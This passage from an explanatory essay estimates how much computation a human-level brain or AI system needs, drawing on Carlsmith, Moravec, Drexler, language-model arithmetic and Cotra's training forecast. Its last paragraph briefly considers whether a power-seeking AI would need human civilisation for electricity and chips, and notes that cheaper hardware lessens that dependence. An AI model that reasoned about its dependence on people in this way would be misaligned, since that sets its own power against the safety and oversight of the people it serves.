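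Leaving out the cerebellum might be reasonable for a machine that only has to write code, but probably not for one that has to do the full range of human tasks. Carlsmith also doubts that missing parts could change the estimate by a factor of ten, and the figures above support him, since even removing half of everything would only halve the total.

### Reasons to expect an efficient brain

Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so an animal that could do the same things with less tissue would have an advantage. Carlsmith would find it very surprising if large, energy-intensive parts of the brain were strictly unnecessary. He also thinks we might expect brains to have evolved to use every available mechanism for processing information quickly and efficiently.

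This is a good argument that the brain has no useless regions, but a weaker one that no other method could do the same work with less computation. Natural selection can only favour designs that arise by small changes from existing ones, and it tends to save food rather than FLOPs. Erik De Schutter's remark that evolution adds complexity doesn't settle the matter either, because an added mechanism may do something new and essential, or it may correct a fault in an older mechanism, as the crab's temperature compensation seems to.

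Some cellular chemistry is close to a physical limit. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. Kempes and colleagues calculated in 2017 that cells assemble proteins using about ten times this minimum, which is several orders of magnitude more efficient than the best supercomputers. However, protein assembly is a different process from thinking, and it is much older than brains, so evolution has had longer to improve it.

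Sandberg applies the same limit to the brain in two ways and gets very different results. At 20 watts, the brain could erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits per second, or about 8 million per synapse. If each synapse did as much work as a Hodgkin–Huxley model, at 1.2 million FLOP/s, it could erase only about seven bits per operation. Ordinary digital arithmetic normally erases more than that, so the synapse would be remarkably efficient. (Sandberg's own figures differ from these because he uses a minimum less than half the one above.)

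His other calculation starts from a simple network model in which each spike loses about one bit of information. With 10^11 neurons firing once per second, the minimum power is 3 × 10^-10 watts, and the brain uses nearly 10^11 times as much. The brain therefore looks almost perfectly efficient or extremely wasteful depending on how much computation you assume it does, so neither result is evidence for a particular FLOP/s figure.

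Energy efficiency is also separate from the number of operations. Sandberg reports an estimate that a synaptic transmission takes about 10^-14 joules. A Titan X, a graphics processor of the time, used about 4,000 times as much for one FLOP. Synapses are therefore very efficient hardware, but a machine with a bigger power supply could still need fewer operations.

### How much to take off the estimate

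Even very cheap substitutes reduce the total only in proportion to how much of the brain they replace. If a machine can replace a share p of the brain's computation with something s times cheaper, what remains is:

1 − p + p/s

Replacing 10% of the brain with substitutes that need a third of the computation, like the basic timer, leaves 93% of the total computation. Replacing half of the brain with substitutes that need a thousandth of the computation still leaves about 50%. A tenfold reduction requires replacing at least 90%, but the examples here involve only about a dozen neurons in a crustacean's stomach and one in a locust.

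Evolutionary constraints could justify lowering the two sums by a factor of two or three at most, from 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s to between 7 × 10^12 and 10^13. Even that is generous, since it assumes that at least half of the brain's computation has substitutes that need far less computation. If the estimate has already been lowered by averaging over noisy neurons, lowering it again because biological parts are unreliable would count the same saving twice. A much larger reduction would require a replacement for a piece of cortex that does something difficult, including the learning, with far less computation, and nobody has found one by listing the constraints that evolution faced.

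## Check the figure against working AI systems and use it in a forecast

Studying the brain has not yet produced a low-computation replacement for a piece of cortex, but engineers have built systems that do some of the cortex's work, such as recognising speech and writing code. They also know how many operations these systems perform. The functional method takes a system that does the job of part of the brain and scales its computation up to the whole brain. This provides a check on the mechanistic estimate that doesn't depend on which biological details matter.

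### Why the estimate needs an outside check

The mechanistic method requires you to decide what to count, and it gives you no way to check that decision. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which you can understand a system that processes information: the task it performs, the algorithm it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. If you decide to count the operations in the brain's algorithm, you may still have to choose a level, since Carlsmith points out that even an engineered chip has several algorithmic levels. If you wanted to play Donkey Kong "the way the MOS 6502 does it", you could copy the chip's transistors, logic gates, adders or instructions, and the amount of computation would depend on which you chose.

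By one standard he considers, a good method should give a chip's actual FLOP/s when applied to that chip. For the V100, counting transistors gives far too high a figure and counting large blocks gives too low a one, but we can tell only because we already know the chip's FLOP/s. We don't know the brain's, so an estimate of 10^12 FLOP/s from a coarse model and one of 10^17 from a detailed model can look equally reasonable.

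### Moravec's retina estimate

Hans Moravec made an early functional estimate in 1988, using the retina. About a million ganglion cells send signals from each retina to the brain. Moravec assumed that each one reports on a small patch of the visual field by detecting edges and motion, which took about 100 calculations in his experience with robot vision. People can't distinguish separate images that arrive faster than about ten per second, so he allowed ten detections per second:

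10^6 cells × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 10^9 calculations per second

He then multiplied by 100,000, roughly the ratio of the brain's mass to the retina's, to get 10^14 for the whole brain. Other ways of scaling give very different totals. Carlsmith compares several:

| Scaled by | Brain ÷ retina | Calculations per second for the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10^3 to 10^4 | 10^12 to 10^13 |
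| Energy use | 4 × 10^3 | 4 × 10^12 |
| Mass or volume | 4 × 10^3 to 10^5 | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 |
| Synapses | 10^5 to 10^6 | 10^14 to 10^15 |

Moravec preferred to compare the retina with the brain by mass and volume because the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Anders Sandberg objected that the two tissues are too different to compare by volume and preferred to count neurons. Even the retina's mass is uncertain, since Moravec took it to be 0.02 grams and another source gives 0.4 grams. The same starting figure for the retina can therefore lead to a total below 10^13 FLOP/s or to a total 100 times higher.

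The starting figure may also be too low, because Moravec's estimate leaves out several things the retina does. The retina adapts to different light levels, anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, and suppresses vision while the eyes jump from one point to another.

Neural networks that predict the retina's output take far more computation. In 2019, Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained one to predict how salamander ganglion cells respond to natural scenes. Carlsmith calculates that a version for 2,500 cells would take about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, or roughly 10^7 per cell. At that rate, a human retina would take 10^13. A 2017 network by Batty and colleagues, trained on primate cells, gives about 10^14 for the retina. Scaling these two figures up to the brain gives estimates of 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

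He considers this only weak evidence for a high figure, because nobody has shown that networks this large are necessary. Predicting when each cell will spike is also a stricter task than finding edges and motion. An image classifier can name the main object in a larger, colour picture ten times a second using about 10^10 FLOP/s, half of what the salamander network uses. The classifier has to detect edges to do this, so the retina's work probably takes less computation than the network that predicts its spikes.

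The retina is also unrepresentative of the brain. It is more specialised than most of the brain, probably learns less and has fewer feedback connections. Moravec thought it might do more computation than average for its size, because vision is so important to survival. If he was right, scaling up from the retina overestimates the brain's total computation.

### Drexler's estimates from speech and translation

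In 2019 Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, applied the functional method to systems that do recognisably human jobs. Baidu's Deep Speech 2 could transcribe spoken English and Mandarin about as accurately as people could, using roughly 10^9 FLOP/s. Drexler assumed that the same job takes at least 0.1% of the brain's activity:

10^9 ÷ 0.001 = 10^12 FLOP/s

He calculated that Google's translation system, which approached human quality, would need 10^11 FLOP/s to translate one sentence per second. He assumed that translating uses 1% of the brain, which gives 10^13 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

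Drexler used comparisons like these to argue that a machine with 10^15 FLOP/s probably equals or exceeds the brain's capacity. His ratios of the machine's capacity to the brain's ranged from 10 to 1,000, which imply a brain of 10^12 to 10^14 FLOP/s. Carlsmith reports the estimates but did not check them.

The assumed shares of the brain affect the result as much as the measured computation does. If speech recognition takes 0.01% of the brain instead of 0.1%, the first estimate rises to 10^13. Ray Kurzweil also used 0.1%, for a system that works out where sounds come from, but that system took 10^11 calculations per second, so his estimate was 10^14. Equal shares of one brain are unlikely to perform amounts of computation that differ by a factor of 100, so either the shares are wrong or some of these programs use far more computation than the job requires.

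### The same calculation for a language model

Language models now do many jobs that used to need separate systems, which makes them a better test. Their computation depends mainly on the number of active parameters. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and the active ones are those the model uses for each token, a word or part of a word. Take an illustrative model with 50 billion active parameters. Each one takes about two FLOPs per token, one to multiply and one to add:

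2 × 50 × 10^9 = 10^11 FLOPs per token

The model needs about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s at five tokens per second, which is close to human reading speed, and about 10^13 FLOP/s at 100 tokens per second.

The faster rate matters because many models write out long reasoning before they answer. One of Carlsmith's example tasks is to solve a complex software problem within an hour. At five tokens per second, a model can write 18,000 tokens in an hour. If it needs 360,000, it has to run at 100 tokens per second to finish within the hour. Trying ten solutions in parallel at that speed would take 10^14 FLOP/s. So the compute the same model needs can range from well below 10^13 FLOP/s to well above it, depending on how hard the problem is.

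Since Drexler's estimates, AI has mostly progressed in how much a single system can do. The illustrative model uses about 2.5 × 10^12 FLOPs for a sentence of 25 tokens, 25 times Drexler's figure for Google's translator. But language models of roughly that size can also summarise a report, write a program and answer questions about chemistry. This is good evidence that a large part of what people do with language takes no more than 10^13 FLOP/s, and perhaps much less.

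### What the language-model figure leaves out

The figure of 10^11 FLOPs per token ignores the cost of a long context. A standard language model compares each new token with all the earlier ones, which takes roughly this many FLOPs:

4 × layers × width × earlier tokens

The width is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token. In an illustrative model with 60 layers and a width of 8,000, comparing a new token with 100,000 earlier ones takes about 2 × 10^11 FLOPs. That is twice the computation for the parameters, so including it triples the total, to 1.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s at five tokens per second or 3 × 10^13 at 100. Developers can reduce this by limiting some layers to part of the context.

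Vision needs its own compute estimate. The classifier in the retina comparison names only one object in each picture. EfficientDet-D7, an object detector from 2020 that also locates each object, takes about 3 × 10^11 FLOPs per image, or 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s at ten images per second. Human vision also builds a three-dimensional model of the surroundings and predicts what will happen next.

A language model's parameters normally stay fixed while it runs, so it can use what is in its context but doesn't learn a skill over several months as an employee does. If the rough factor of two for gradient descent applies, continuous learning would double the computation. But nobody knows whether gradient descent alone would be enough, because a network that keeps training on new material tends to lose some of what it learned before.

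Adding these up gives a total that doesn't depend on any assumption about shares of the brain:

| Part | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Language at 5 tokens per second, with a long context | 1.5 × 10^12 |
| Object detection at 10 images per second | 3 × 10^12 |
| Subtotal | 4.5 × 10^12 |
| Doubled to allow for learning | 9 × 10^12 |

The total is just under 10^13 FLOP/s, but it doesn't include hearing, touch or movement. At 100 tokens per second, the language part alone would exceed 10^13 FLOP/s.

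It also omits whatever these systems still can't do. Language models fail at some tasks that people manage, especially long ones that depend on judgement and on remembering what happened weeks ago. A failure doesn't show how much computation the task needs, because the model may have plenty of computation but lack the right training. Even so, you can't count the task as covered. The same calculation would be more informative for the most capable models, but most of their developers don't publish the number of active parameters.

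### What fraction of a brain does a system replace?

The alternative to adding up systems is to do what Drexler did and divide by a share. For the language model without a long context, the results look like this:

| Share of the brain that the model replaces | At 5 tokens per second | At 100 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10^12 FLOP/s | 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s |
| 10% | 5 × 10^12 | 10^14 |
| 1% | 5 × 10^13 | 10^15 |

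At the slower speed, the whole-brain figure stays below 10^13 FLOP/s if the model replaces more than 5% of the brain. At the faster speed, the model would have to replace the whole brain for the figure to stay below that limit.

The share may not have a true value. Carlsmith compares the problem to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. That question may not have an answer, not even a minimum such as a millionth, because the wheelbarrow does something useful in a way that doesn't correspond to any part of a leg.

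His own estimate from the visual cortex varies widely with the assumptions. He starts with the image classifier EfficientNet-B2, which takes 10^9 FLOPs per picture, or 10^10 FLOP/s at ten pictures per second. At the low end, he assumes that classifying pictures takes 10% of the visual cortex's capacity and that a fully human-level classifier would need ten times the computation. At the high end, he assumes 1% of V1, the first cortical area to process vision, and 1,000 times the computation. The whole-brain estimates range from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, and he says the inputs are very made-up.

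Recordings from the visual cortex don't help much in choosing a share. Cadena and colleagues recorded 307 neurons in monkey V1, and the image shown explained more than 15% of the variation in firing for only about half of them. In mice, V1 activity also depends on how the animal is moving and where it thinks it is. Several experts Carlsmith consulted rejected the view that each area of the cortex has one job that an artificial system could take over.

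Measuring how much of the brain is active during a task doesn't solve the problem either, because mental arithmetic uses many neurons but takes a computer almost no computation. Drexler's method works best for tasks that brains evolved to do well, such as recognising objects, and less well for reading and translation, which are recent inventions.

Large language models also surpass people in some ways, such as writing in dozens of languages and recalling facts from far more subjects than any one person can. Some of their parameters presumably serve abilities that a human-level system wouldn't need. A model that knew only what one person knows might be considerably smaller, although people have found it hard to train small models that reason as well as large ones.

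Another check compares the brain as a whole with computer hardware, without using shares. Paul Christiano estimated that the brain sends about 10^11 bytes per second between nearby neurons and 10^9 over long distances. A V100 moves 10^12 bytes per second to and from its memory and 3 × 10^11 to other chips. If brains and chips have a similar ratio of communication to computation, the brain should need no more than the V100's 10^14 FLOP/s. But the research group AI Impacts measured communication by how fast supercomputers can search a network, and got 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith gives neither estimate much weight. The two estimates differ by a factor of at least 100, and neither comes close to showing that 10^13 FLOP/s is enough.

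### Don't multiply the reductions together

There are now several separate reasons to think that a per-neuron or per-synapse estimate is too high. It is tempting to turn each one into a factor and divide by all of them. Carlsmith's comparison with computers gives a factor of 2 × 10^5 from counting transistors and another of 10^6 from emulating a chip. Applying both to his central estimate gives:

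10^15 ÷ (2 × 10^5 × 10^6) = 5,000 FLOP/s

That is about what five of the 1970s processors in the emulation example could do, assuming 1,000 FLOP/s each. At that speed, the language model would take 20 million seconds, or about eight months, to produce one token.

The answer is absurd because both factors measure the excess that comes from modelling a machine at too low a level, so using both removes it twice.

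The arguments about the brain overlap in the same way. Suppose that 1,000 neurons all carry one noisy signal. A researcher studying noise will conclude that the neurons can be averaged, one studying dimensionality will find that they encode a single variable, and one studying evolution will point out that unreliable parts forced the brain to use so many. All three have found the same 999 spare neurons. If each divides the estimate by 1,000, it falls by a factor of a billion, when the right factor is at most 1,000.

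You can avoid this by describing one model and calculating once how many FLOP/s it needs. Each argument then changes an input to the model instead of dividing the total. In the coarse model with 10^7 populations, evidence about noise affects how many neurons can share a population, and evidence about dimensionality affects how many variables each population needs. The total of 2.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s already includes both. An argument about evolution lowers that total further only if a machine could leave out some specific part of this model.

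If you can't write down a model, you can estimate how much further a second argument would lower the figure if the first were already true. Suppose averaging lowers it by a factor of ten and evolutionary constraints seem to lower it by a factor of three, but half of that second reduction (on a logarithmic scale) comes from noise that averaging already accounts for. The constraints then add a factor of only about 1.7, so the combined reduction is about 17 instead of 30.

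The calculation has to include the increases as well as the reductions, because applying only the reductions gives a low figure whatever the true value is. For the coarse model, using 2,000 steps per second instead of 100 raises the estimate to 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s, and gradient descent doubles that to 10^14.

### How likely is a figure below 10^13?

The table at the end of Carlsmith's report has a row for models that don't represent every neuron and synapse and need less than 10^13 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that something in this range is enough, even for a model fairly similar to a brain.

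His appendix gives probabilities for one type of brain model, which he chose because it fits the mechanistic evidence best. His median estimate for running that model is about 10^15 FLOP/s, a hundred times more than 10^13, so he sees at most an even chance that 10^13 would be enough for it. For systems of any design, he says only that 10^15 is more likely than not enough and that a need for more than 10^21 is unlikely. More specific probabilities would depend on how efficient algorithms can be in theory, which he didn't investigate.

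The first question is whether a system of any design could match the brain's task performance with 10^13 FLOP/s or less, given the right software. A probability of 20% to 40% seems reasonable, mainly because artificial systems already do so much with so little computation, and developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less. A higher probability seems hard to justify because the 9 × 10^12 total above leaves out several abilities and assumes that the model never has to write quickly.

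For a coarse model of the brain itself that simulates populations of neurons instead of individual ones, 10% to 25% is more appropriate. Such a model works only if averaging works for groups of thousands of neurons, about ten variables are enough to describe each group, and updating those variables takes little compute. The evidence for each condition is mixed, and no such model has learned a demanding task. These ranges are judgements, and a single good experiment could change them a lot.

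Much lower figures are harder to defend. At 10^11 FLOP/s, a language model with 50 billion active parameters would produce about one token per second, with no compute left for sight, movement or learning. A system could be far more efficient than that model, but giving that a probability above 5% would require a specific reason to expect it.

### What a lower figure does to a forecast

Moravec and Kurzweil used brain estimates to predict when computers as powerful as a brain would become affordable. The usual objection is that powerful hardware is useless without the right software. AI developers produce that software through training, so Ajeya Cotra, then Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, tried to address the objection in a 2020 forecast by estimating how much computation training would need.

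Her forecast started with the brain's FLOP/s and adjusted it for how efficient AI systems were likely to be compared with brains, which gave the size of the model to be trained. She then estimated how much computation the training would take, under several assumptions about how much experience the model would need, and compared the results with projections of how much computation developers could afford each year.

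If the training requirement is proportional to the brain estimate, cutting the estimate from 10^15 to 10^13 FLOP/s makes training 100 times cheaper. Suppose that the computation in the largest training runs grows fivefold each year. The time saved is then:

log 100 ÷ log 5 ≈ 2.9 years

So even a hundredfold reduction makes the date less than three years earlier. The effect would be larger if training data had to grow in proportion to model size. Training compute would then grow with the square of model size, so a hundredfold reduction would cut it by a factor of 10,000 and make the date about 5.7 years earlier.

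A lower estimate may also leave the forecast date unchanged. One of Cotra's assumptions was that training might take as much computation as a brain performs while a person grows up. At 10^15 FLOP/s, a billion seconds (about 32 years) comes to 10^24 FLOPs. Training takes about six FLOPs per active parameter per token, so training a model with 50 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text (both illustrative figures) uses 3 × 10^24 FLOPs. If computation were the only obstacle, such a model would already have had enough. Lowering the brain estimate to 10^13 FLOP/s reduces the requirement to 10^22 FLOPs, but this can't bring forward a date that has already passed. The training method and the data remain uncertain.

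For this reason, Carlsmith thinks the most important figure for predicting AI progress is how much computation the first human-built systems to match people will use. A design that needs only 10^13 FLOP/s might be possible but take decades to find, in which case developers would first match people with a design that needs more. He considers functional estimates especially relevant here because they are based on systems that people have already built.

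Forecasters in 2025 and 2026 need brain estimates less than Cotra did in 2020, because they can measure what AI systems do and extrapolate from that without assuming anything about neurons. A brain estimate is still useful for judging whether available hardware could in principle be enough. But AI companies now own computers that can reach most plausible estimates, so the answer is usually yes whether the figure is 10^13 or 10^15 FLOP/s.

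### Counting digital minds

The brain estimate more directly affects calculations of how many human-like AI systems could run at once. The simplest calculation divides the available computing power by the brain estimate, assuming each system needs that much. With 10^21 FLOP/s, you could run a million systems at 10^15 FLOP/s each, or 100 million at 10^13.

This matters to people who think such systems might deserve moral consideration. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) expects there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though his uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. He counts a system as a digital mind if it has enough of certain observable traits, such as stable goals, a consistent personality, general intelligence and the ability to learn. A system could qualify without matching a human brain, so it might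 need much less computation than either figure.

Earlier attempts, such as Nick Bostrom's in 2003, counted basic operations. Shiller mostly counts individuals by the roles they fill, such as virtual friends or office workers. He makes one projection from the demand for such systems and another from the supply of AI chips, and concludes that computing power is unlikely to be the main limit. If he is right, a lower estimate of the brain's computing power would raise the number of minds that could exist much more than the number that will exist. Memory could also limit the number, unless many individuals share one stored model.

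A lower figure also affects how much a single AI system could do without human help. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* considers whether an AI that sought power would have a reason to keep human civilisation going, since it might depend on people for electricity and replacement chips. The AI would presumably depend on them less if it could run on one gaming PC than if it needed thousands of high-end processors. A system would need at least ten V100s to run at 10^15 FLOP/s, but a tenth of one would be enough at 10^13, provided that it also had enough memory.
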